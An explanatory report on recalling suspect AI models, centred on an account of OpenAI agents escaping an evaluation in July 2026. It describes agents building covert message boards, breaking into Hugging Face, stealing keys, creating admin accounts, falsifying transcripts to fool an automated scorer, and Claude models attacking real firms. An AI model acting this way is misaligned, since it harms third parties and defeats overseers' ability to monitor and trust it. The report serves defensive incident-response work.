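# Model recall: incident response when the deployed AI model is the suspect

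## What a model recall is

In a model recall, an organisation takes a suspect AI model out of use, along with its copies, the models derived from it and the agents that run on it, and then verifies that all of them are out of use. It is a kind of incident response, which security teams developed to deal with break-ins and malicious software. The name comes from consumer product recalls. A carmaker with a faulty brake part has to work out which cars contain it, reach the owners and get the cars off the road, and much of that work is tracing.

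Suppose a company runs forty agents, programs in which an AI model carries out tasks largely by itself, such as answering customers' letters, checking invoices or writing code. Twenty-six of them use a model that a vendor runs on its own servers. The other fourteen use three models that the company trained from a single publicly downloadable model and keeps on its own machines. The security team then learns that the downloadable model occasionally changes account numbers when it copies them. Nobody has broken in. The team has to decide which agents to stop, and it may not know which ones use the suspect model or one derived from it.

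### The terms

A stored model is a set of files. The largest hold its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model behaves. Others hold the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. A *model artifact* is one specific stored set of these files. A company may use the same model name for many artifacts over time, so engineers tell artifacts apart by computing a *hash* of each file, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes. Two files with the same hash are for practical purposes identical, even if their names differ. However, a faulty file that has been trivially edited will have a new hash and still have the same fault.

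A *checkpoint* is the weights of a model saved at one point in training. A *descendant* is a model that someone has made from another, and there are several ways to make one:

- fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples;
- quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs more cheaply;
- merging, which combines the weights of several models;
- adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour;
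- distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of the old one.

The company's three models were fine-tuned from the original, so their hashes differ from the original's and a search for its hash will find none of them. Their *lineage*, the record of which models came from which, connects them to the original. The company can keep this record in an *AI bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the models, data, software and dependencies in an AI system.

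An *agent* is a model running in a loop with tools, credentials and often memory, able to act on other systems. The *harness* is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it instructions, tools and limits. A *binding* is the record of which artifact or endpoint an agent uses. An *endpoint* is the network address at which a model answers requests. For the twenty-six agents on the vendor's model, the binding may lead only to an *alias*, a model name that the provider can point to a different artifact while the company's settings stay the same. Some organisations send all their model calls through a *gateway*, a service that can log or block them.

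A team can *narrow* an agent or *suspend* it. Narrowing reduces what the agent may do (its tools, data, network or write access) while leaving it running. Suspending stops it from running until someone clears it. For example, a team could narrow an invoice agent by removing its write access to the payment system but still letting it read invoices. Narrowing keeps part of the service running, but it protects only against harm the agent would have done using the access it lost. The invoice agent can still show a wrong account number to the clerk who now makes the payment by hand.

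### Ordinary incident response

The current US guidance on incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It arranges the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, and Respond includes containment and eradication. The six functions replaced a four-phase cycle from 2012, which is still in use. In an abstract for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in May, Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, called the four phases proven.

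When an attacker enters a server with a stolen password, a prepared company already has an inventory of its systems, a written plan, and named people with the authority to disconnect systems. It detects the attack through monitoring and declares an incident. It contains the incident, or keeps it from spreading, by disconnecting the server from the network. It eradicates the cause by deleting the attacker's software, disabling the stolen account and fixing whatever vulnerability the attacker used. It then recovers by checking a backup for tampering, rebuilding the server from it and monitoring the restored system.

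All seven example incidents that Nelson and colleagues list begin with an attacker. Their formal definition, taken from a 2014 US statute, is broader and includes any violation of security policies, so it can cover a model overstepping its limits without anyone directing it to. The response steps that follow are harder to apply to such a case.

### What changes when the suspect is a model

In a model recall, there may be no intruder to expel. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for the same NIST workshop, separates incidents in which AI is attacked from those in which AI causes the harm. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance specific to the second kind, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes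 significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system is the target.

NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model (one that someone has secretly trained to misbehave on a signal) as the primary cause of a control incident, because they regard those actions as instructed. This distinction matters less for a recall, because the model has to come out of service whether it was backdoored or misbehaves without instruction. Whoever planted a backdoor may have finished months ago without ever touching the company's network, and changing passwords will not remove the backdoor from the weights.

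A faulty model has no line of code to patch. Microsoft describes the root cause of an AI failure as a probability distribution shaped by training data, context and users' inputs, and warns that an investigation may narrow the contributing factors without isolating one defect. A developer can retrain the model or put filters around it, but *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that each such change can alter behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. The repaired system therefore needs a new round of tests. A developer can restore a hacked server from a clean backup made before the hack, but a backup of a faulty model's weights has the same fault. Eradication in a recall therefore usually means replacing one artifact with another.

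The fault may also be intermittent. Meghnagi and colleagues write that the same malicious prompt can succeed in one session and fail in the next, and the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) lists low reproducibility among the main obstacles to finding a cause. A short test can easily miss such a fault. If it appears at random in one answer out of a thousand, a hundred test questions will all come back clean about nine times in ten. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes roughly 3,000 questions. At the same rate, fourteen agents that make 10,000 calls a day between them will produce the fault about ten times a day. A fault that depends on a particular trigger is even harder to find, because a test without the trigger will never reveal it. Microsoft advises responders to contain first and investigate in parallel, which is more urgent when the fault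 is intermittent.

Finally, many agents with different owners may depend on one artifact. Security teams are used to containing an incident by device, server, network, process or account. The Japan AI Safety Institute argues that these units fit AI systems badly because behaviour arises from models, data and outside services together, so responders may isolate too much or too little. In the company above, switching off the machine that hosts the three fine-tuned models would stop all fourteen agents at once, including any that do work the company cannot interrupt. Disabling one agent's account would leave the other thirteen running with the same fault. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend preparing graduated measures for each system, such as revoking an agent's access to one connector (its link to another system) within minutes. They also count at least four owners for any AI incident: the security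 operations team, the AI platform team, the application owner, and the privacy or legal office. With up to fourteen application owners involved, the company needs to decide in advance who may order a shutdown.

### Developer, host and customer

How much of a recall an organisation can carry out depends on where it stands in relation to the weights.

| Position | What it can see | What it can switch off | What it cannot reach |
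|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that holds the weights | Training history, checkpoints, its own descendants, and traffic from its customers so far as it keeps logs | The model, for every customer who calls it through the developer's service | Weights that others have already copied; the customers' own agents |
| Organisation that hosts open weights | The exact files, their hashes, and every request on its own servers | Its own copies and the agents bound to them | The developer's training records; copies that other organisations hold |
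| Customer that calls a model over an API | Its own requests, the answers, and what its agents did with them | Its own agents, their credentials and their calls | The weights; often the identity of the artifact behind an alias |

An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which one program sends requests to another. A developer that provides a model through an API can shut off access to it and can also notice faults early. Nelson and colleagues note that service providers in general can correlate events across their customers and may detect trouble before any one customer does. Sparse logs limit this advantage. Microsoft notes that, to protect privacy, AI systems often keep few records by default and keep them only briefly, which leaves less evidence for an investigation.

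An organization that hosts an open-weight model can examine the weights as closely as it likes and delete them without asking anyone. But it may never receive a warning, because the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know who runs it. The customer can see the least of the model but is best placed to see the consequences, since only the customer can establish, for example, that a particular invoice went to the wrong account.

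Evidence about one incident is spread across several organisations. In a scenario from the Japan AI Safety Institute, an agent that plans a manufacturer's production reads an outside report containing hidden instructions and ships goods in the middle of the night. When the manufacturer asks what happened, the developer says the model is normal, the service provider says the command was unexpected, and the cause remains unclear. Contracts can settle some of this beforehand. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down who does what, how information flows and whether a provider may deactivate a service on the customer's behalf.

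An organisation can hold more than one position. The company with forty agents is a customer for twenty-six of them and a host for the other fourteen. It is also the developer of its three fine-tuned models, and if it has passed any of them to a subsidiary or a client, it has to send its own recall notice.

### Where the idea comes from

In 2023 a US Senate hearing on AI took up the question of how to recall dangerous models from the market. That September the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, published the first detailed proposal for doing something of the kind. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, observed that research on catastrophic risk had concentrated on testing models before release and had very little to offer for the time after it. They borrowed four stages from NIST's 2012 guide: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and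 recovery and follow-up. For the execution stage they listed five kinds of correction, which a developer can combine:

- blocking certain users, or admitting only approved ones;
- limiting how often users can call the model;
- removing capabilities or features;
- prohibiting certain uses;
- shutting the model down.

One of their invented cases comes close to a full recall. An instance of a newly released model hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power, and about 15% of answers are unrelated to the question. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. The executives are asleep, so the night shift shuts the model down on the authority of its written plan. Afterwards the developer cancels its planned fine-tuning runs and declines to fall back on earlier models until it knows whether they have the same tendency, although nobody has yet caught them doing anything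 wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues also expected shutdowns to become harder as customers came to depend on a model. Their two precedents were Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, which lasted three days. Neither was available long enough for others to build much on it. They said that their scheme applies only to models behind an interface that the developer or another upstream party controls, and that most of the restrictions are unenforceable for open weights. Anyone hosting open weights is therefore left to run their own recall.

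*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treated the same corrections as one layer of a wider defence, but organisations were slower to put such plans in place. At the end of that year, Tech Policy Press (2024) published an assessment that the public safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. In October 2026, Hengesbaugh (2026) wrote in *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's column for privacy professionals, that not many organisations had updated their response plans for AI incidents. By then, OpenAI had shut down an internal model family under pressure, and Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a US government order.

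### The order of steps

Each step in a recall uses the results of the one before it, but in practice the steps overlap. For example, a team may restrict the most dangerous agents before it is sure of the cause. Teams that have rehearsed the sequence will know which of their records are missing.

1. Establish that the model is the likely cause, and declare a recall.
2. Find every copy and descendant of the suspect artifact.
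3. Find every agent that runs on any of them.
4. Narrow or suspend those agents together.
5. Preserve the evidence and check what the agents have already done.
6. Return the agents to service on a model that has passed its tests, and verify that the suspect artifact no longer runs anywhere.

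## How OpenAI shut down a model family in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 19 and 29 July, OpenAI stopped the evaluation and shut down the family of research models behind most of the activity. It also moved their weights into restricted storage. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with dates for most of these steps and for the earlier warnings.

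The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. Two models took part in the break-in. One was an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, called Internal Model 1 in OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration among agents, and only a small number of staff used it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public but which ran here with reduced safeguards. Two researchers from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research later reviewed the agents' behaviour. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on Internal Model 1 and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

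Nobody had instructed the agents to attack another company, so the case fits NIST, NSA and CISA's definition of a control incident.

### The warnings from May to July

The agents were not supposed to reach the internet on their own. They installed software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its research network. In May, during training runs, agents began leaving notes for one another there, and the notes grew into a message board that OpenAI had neither planned nor approved. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access, but training and evaluation continued.

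On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. This is the hardest of the missed chances to explain, because the responders had already identified the evaluation and the channel, and the break-in at Hugging Face was still two weeks away.

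Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down. An alert followed on 5 July, and WIRED noted that OpenAI has not explained the delay. This time the security team opened an incident and found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had gained administrator-level control. It took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known hole and rebuilt the service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

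On 5 and 6 July, the team followed the usual steps of incident response. It contained the damage, removed what it believed was the cause, and restored a clean system. But it treated Artifactory as the problem and put the same model back to work alongside it. Rebuilding Artifactory had deleted the old messages, but it could not change what Internal Model 1 had learned while the old message board was in use. OpenAI later found that its training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings and improvising ways to communicate, and it believes this made the second message board more likely. Taking the model out of use on 5 July would have addressed that cause.

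Accounts differ on whether the security team could have known this. According to WIRED, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes the security consultant Jake Williams, who argued that the team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory and called its failure to add monitoring when it rebuilt the service "nothing short of negligence".

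Both accounts can be true. The leaders who handled the July incident may not have known about the board, but the responders of 27 June and the team that had seen it in May did. What they knew did not reach the people deciding whether to restart. OpenAI concedes most of this. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the companion post of the same day that they "should have". The post also lists weaknesses in escalating early warnings among the causes of the incident.

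### The shutdown, step by step

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been breached, without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had touched its data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the breach only about a week after it happened. By then the attack had ended without OpenAI deciding to stop it. According to METR, activity dropped on 12 July when a large share of the agents' runs finished at the same moment, for reasons the reviewers could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

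At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems, which agents were now attacking, finally set off the response. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
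| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all; disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents used for messages; removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created; cut the research environment's outbound network access; linked the activity to Hugging Face and informed the company |
| 21 July | Disclosed its role publicly |
| By 23 July | Listed all workloads on the family of research models as shut down, and locked the weights |
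| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference (running a model to get outputs) for Internal Model 1 and for models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found one more checkpoint of the same family, with little traffic, and shut it down |

The steps taken in the first two days dealt with an evaluation, a network and a set of accounts. Steps that dealt with the model itself came three to five days later. The likely reason, according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page OpenAI updated through September, is that the company first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a case of models behaving in ways it had not intended. Blocking ExploitGym stopped the activity that responders could see, but not other work on the same model. Cutting network access did restrict that other work, so in this report's terms OpenAI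 narrowed many of its agents before it suspended them.

OpenAI stopped training and inference for a model on 25 July, although it had listed that model's workloads as shut down two days earlier. The reason is unclear. The first list may have left out some training jobs, or the derived models may have taken longer to trace. OpenAI writes only that the workloads "were reported shut down" by 23 July, without saying whether anyone had checked.

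OpenAI recalled the main suspect but kept GPT-5.6 Sol in service, although agents running on Sol had broken into a Hugging Face server and copied private data. The company argues that the version it sells has safeguards that the evaluation lacked, and its later comparison of the two set-ups supports this. METR's reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of the attack. They acknowledged that they could not rule out deception by the model, which had taken part in the attack, though they noticed none.

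### The checkpoint that turned up on 29 July

On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model. A day later it found another checkpoint from the same family still running. That checkpoint had stayed in operation for six days after OpenAI counted the whole family as shut down. The public statement may still have been accurate, because it referred to a single model.

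OpenAI does not say how it found the checkpoint or what the checkpoint was doing. It describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", which suggests why the search took so long. Responders who look for models by their activity will quickly find the evaluations with thousands of agents, but they can easily miss a checkpoint that answers a few requests a day. A training run can save many checkpoints, and a researcher may start one for a small experiment and forget about it. To be sure of finding them all without relying on traffic, responders need a list of every saved checkpoint and a record of where each one has been copied and loaded.

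Locking the stored weights does not close this gap by itself, because a program that has already loaded a model has a copy in memory and can keep using it after the file becomes unavailable. This could explain how a checkpoint survived the lockdown of 23 July, though OpenAI has not said so. OpenAI was also as well placed as anyone can be to carry out a recall, since it had trained the models, held the weights and ran the machines, and nobody outside the company was using them. Hosts and customers lack some of these advantages and will probably miss more copies.

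OpenAI kept the weights but isolated the family's checkpoints in restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations, and began replacing the encryption keys so that old keys would no longer open the files. Deleting everything would have been simpler, but it would have destroyed evidence about the incident, which attorneys general from 15 states had written to ask OpenAI to preserve. Because of the quarantine, METR's reviewers could not query Internal Model 1, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The reviewers could read what the model's agents had written in July but could not test what the model would do under other conditions.

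OpenAI writes that it stopped "derivative models" but does not name them or define the term. The term presumably covers models fine-tuned from Internal Model 1, but it is less clear whether it covers models distilled from it. The METR review did not cover whether Internal Model 1 had contributed indirectly to OpenAI's products, for example by generating training data for them.

### Why stopping one model was not enough

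On 13 July, agents stole a signing key, which Artifactory uses to prove that a login is genuine. Six days later, in a separate evaluation run, agents on a different model found the key material and the code for using it, which earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The new agents used these to create a new administrator login for themselves. Their model belonged to the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned release, but had gone through different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

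If OpenAI had shut down Internal Model 1 completely on 14 July, the key would still have been there on 19 July, and the agents on the other model could still have used it. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol had already done something similar during the attack, when it took a Hugging Face credential from the message board and used it to read protected data. Agents had also replaced a trusted test image in Artifactory's cache with one of their own. Any later workload might have loaded that image, but OpenAI found no evidence that one did.

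A recall therefore has to deal with what the suspect agents left behind, such as accounts, keys, altered files and messages to other agents. OpenAI did much of this on 20 July, when it removed the administrator accounts, disabled the repositories that had carried messages and began rebuilding the compromised systems. If it had cleaned up but left the model running, as it did in early July, the agents could have started again. Without the cleanup, the next model could have inherited their access.

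The other model is harder to judge, because OpenAI has not said whether it was as ready as Internal Model 1 to look for ways around its limits or simply came across a key that worked. OpenAI's account also does not make clear whether the shutdown of the research family included this model. The METR review did not examine these events, because OpenAI had ended the review period at 13 July.

### The changes OpenAI promised

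OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already had a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical AI safety incidents. In August, OpenAI promised to add rules for misaligned behaviour. These will set out which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a return to service. OpenAI has not published which roles hold these powers.

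Automated monitors now read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, along with the actions it takes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Under the most specific of the new rules, OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. OpenAI is also working on a mechanism to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

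The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule would have stopped it unless someone could show that the alert was mistaken, and the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. However, the rule applies only to alerts that OpenAI classes as most severe. The June alert came from a network tool, and the rule would have made a difference only if someone had rated scanning and an improvised message board as that severe, which the on-call staff evidently did not.

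OpenAI says its current monitors, had they been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after improving the monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would handle behaviour nobody has seen before.

OpenAI is also building tools that find and halt evaluations across the organisation. Responders will be able to select what to halt by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. The selectors do not include the model or its lineage, although "agent type", which OpenAI does not define, might include the underlying model.

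Selecting workloads by evaluation task would have caught the ExploitGym runs of 19 July but missed a checkpoint of the same family that someone was using for another purpose. The checkpoint found on 29 July may have been such a case. To carry out a recall, responders need to be able to halt everything that runs on a given checkpoint or on anything made from it, including evaluations, training jobs and ordinary use. OpenAI appears to have some of the records needed to do this. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and it could hardly enforce that without knowing which workloads use which models.

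OpenAI also slowed its own research. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It was also delaying the release of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 18 November OpenAI announced that it now monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

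### The METR and Redwood review

The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They read a copy of the message board and some 1,300 agent transcripts, with AI doing much of the transcript reading. About 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them on tasks that were often impossible. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined anyway.

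Suspending individual agents, even the most active one, would probably have achieved little, because their knowledge was already on the board and other agents were ready to continue. An agent posted a working technique on the morning of 11 July, and within hours hundreds of others had stopped their other work to use it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it quickly. One agent acted as a coordinator and at first sent about a fifth of all the assignments on the board, but by 11 July its share had fallen to about 5% as other coordinators took over.

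The reviewers also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases the reviewers noticed were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, not at human readers. Still, anyone reconstructing what a suspect agent did has to allow for its log being wrong.

The review does not cover the shutdown itself, because OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies were outside the agreed scope. The dates in the table above come from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the review, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted in the text. The reviewers took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They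 praised the company for inviting them back twice and giving them more data each time.

Others thought the arrangement was too weak. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reported that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford said OpenAI's terms ruled out a truly independent investigation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told her that groups such as METR depend on the companies they investigate for continued access. The reviewers partly concede the point, writing that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting. They stand by their conclusions.

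Nolan's main subject was another incident, which OpenAI confirmed in September only after Reuters had reported it. For about two months, agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity later stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the site. The independent researchers who investigated the wiki took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. In its statement, OpenAI did not say what it had known or when. It said the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish its own framework.

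## Establishing that the model is the cause and declaring a recall

Five kinds of event can start a recall:

- an outside advisory, in which a security company, a researcher or the developer reports a fault in a model that the organisation uses;
- a hash that does not match the one on record for a model file;
- a compromised tokenizer or loader (the program that reads the weights into memory);
- an agent's misbehaviour that its owner has traced to the model;
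- an internal investigation that turns up a problem nobody had reported.

A government can also order a recall, whatever the organisation itself makes of the evidence.

A hash mismatch is the easiest of these to act on. A team can confirm it and load a fresh copy in minutes, and loses little if the cause was only an interrupted download. But a matching hash proves only that the file is the expected one, which may itself be faulty. An attacker can also change the model's behaviour by altering the loader or the tokenizer while the weights still match, so the team needs hashes for those files too. Advisories and reports of misbehaviour are less conclusive, because bad behaviour can have many causes.

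### The DeepSeek-R1 advisory

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That November, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that the model writes less secure code when its instructions mention subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. The researchers ran each of 50 coding tasks five times with each of 121 variants of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Another AI model graded the code and was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a human also graded. The share of vulnerable answers was 19% with no added wording and 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet.

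CrowdStrike ran the raw weights to rule out filters in DeepSeek's app or API, so the finding applies to anyone who hosts the model. A smaller model distilled from R1 showed much the same pattern, often more strongly. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code and suggests that the behavior is an accidental side effect of political training.

The Tibet result is less solid than it looks. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers per variant, so the comparison is between 68 vulnerable answers and about 48. Even if every answer is independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, and CrowdStrike tried 121 variants. It reports statistically significant effects for several of them, including mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, but does not say whether it corrected for the number of variants tested.

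In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher posting as gersonkroiz described four attempts to reproduce the effect, none of which found a noticeable difference. The first ran 20 tasks five times each with two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control. With 100 answers per condition, it would miss a gap the size of CrowdStrike's about seven times in ten. The AI grader also rated 85% of the code as vulnerable with no trigger, which left little room for an increase. The largest attempt used 282 samples from an existing security benchmark and replaced the AI grader with a conventional code scanner. It was a better test, but would still miss such a gap about one time in three. DeepSeek had not officially responded when Tom's Hardware covered an earlier report of CrowdStrike's tests in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

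A company that receives such an advisory also has to check whether it runs the same version of the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics. The publicly released R1 diverged from the other models, but the version hosted by Amazon Web Services did not. For most companies, the CrowdStrike finding is a reason to test R1 on their own prompts and review the code it writes more strictly, but it is weak grounds for a shutdown.

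### Replaying the case with one change at a time

When an agent misbehaves, the model is only one possible cause. Responders can distinguish it from the others by replaying the case and changing one component at a time.

1. Save everything that went into the original run, including the prompts, tool outputs, stored memory, settings, and the hash of the model artifact.
2. Rebuild the run in a sealed environment with simulated tools and dummy credentials.
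3. Replay it unchanged many times and record how often the fault appears.
4. Replace one component, replay the case the same number of times, and compare the rates.
5. Restore that component and replace the next.
6. Put the suspect model into a clean set-up, to see whether the fault follows it.

| Component | What to put in its place | What it suggests if the fault disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The last trusted artifact | The suspect weights contribute to the fault |
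| Loader and tokenizer | Fresh copies from the developer | Someone tampered with them, or the versions do not match |
| System prompt | An earlier or minimal version | Some wording sets the fault off |
| Harness | A simpler harness, or the one used in production | The fault depends on how the harness runs the model |
| Tools | Recorded outputs known to be correct | A tool returned bad data or hidden instructions |
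| Memory | An empty store | An earlier session left something harmful behind |
| Credentials | Dummy accounts with fewer rights | The access made the action possible, though the model may still attempt it |

Suppose an invoice agent alters an account number in 12 of 4,000 replays with nothing changed. The count drops to zero when the last trusted model runs in the same harness, but is 11 when the suspect model runs in a bare harness. Because the fault persists without the original harness and disappears without the suspect model, the company has good reason to blame the model's weights. If the count had dropped to zero in both tests, the fault would depend on the combination of model and harness, and changing either would stop it.

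Responders need to know how often a fault occurs, because an intermittent fault may not show up in a single replay. For the same reason, Meghnagi and colleagues advise investigators to rely mainly on reconstructing events from logs. Agents can falsify their transcripts, as some did in July, but OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its graders and monitors see. Responders should therefore start from records the agent could not edit.

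A customer of a hosted model cannot make all these substitutions, because the provider may filter the model's inputs and outputs. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept failing at ordinary research and news requests because the provider's API cut off answers on politically sensitive topics with the message "unknown error". The agent's owner could easily have mistaken this for a fault in the model or the harness. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell where a closed model's behaviour ends and external filtering begins.

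An organisation that holds the weights can examine the model's internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internals of different models and found a feature in DeepSeek-R1 linked to answers that follow the Chinese government's positions. It then set up a test that turns the feature up and down while the model answers 30 political questions. If the answers shift with the feature, the behaviour comes at least partly from the weights.

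### How many clean replays are enough

If a fault appears with probability p in each replay, the chance that n replays are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. To exclude a fault with 95% confidence, a team needs 299 clean replays if the fault rate is one in a hundred, about 3,000 if it is one in a thousand, and about 30,000 if it is one in ten thousand.

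The formula assumes that the replays are independent, that the fault is equally likely in each, and that the checker detects every fault. Replaying one invoice 3,000 times gives little evidence about other invoices, so the replays should cover the range of real work. If the checker catches only 80% of faults, the team needs 3,750 clean replays instead of 3,000.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the replays contain whatever triggers the fault. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 on data mixtures containing insecure code. In a standard evaluation without a system prompt, the models appeared well behaved at every mixture. With a system prompt about coding, they gave misaligned answers, more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. Teams should therefore replay cases with the exact system prompts they use in production.

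### The same model in a different harness

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With OpenAI's production harness and system prompt, this tendency "can drop over 100x". One passage of the technical report attributes the result to ChatGPT's harness, and another to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary.

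With a difference that large, naming the model as the cause is an incomplete diagnosis. The same weights can be acceptable in one product and dangerous in a research environment, so a recall may need to cover only some of the harnesses that run them.

The result does not rule out the model as the cause, however. OpenAI gives the ratio without the underlying rates, and "can drop" may describe the best case. If a model misbehaved in half of all runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave it misbehaving in one run in 200. The protection also comes from the harness. An organisation that hosts open weights writes its own harness, so it should not assume that the developer's results will apply.

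### Anthropic's incidents of July 2026

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find a secret on another machine. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were online after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments.

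In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

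OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape their test environment, whereas Claude used a connection that someone had left open. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) warns against treating the two cases as interchangeable, but concludes from both that the test environment is part of the security boundary. Anthropic initially diagnosed its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. It also noted, cautiously, that only the newest of the three models had stopped.

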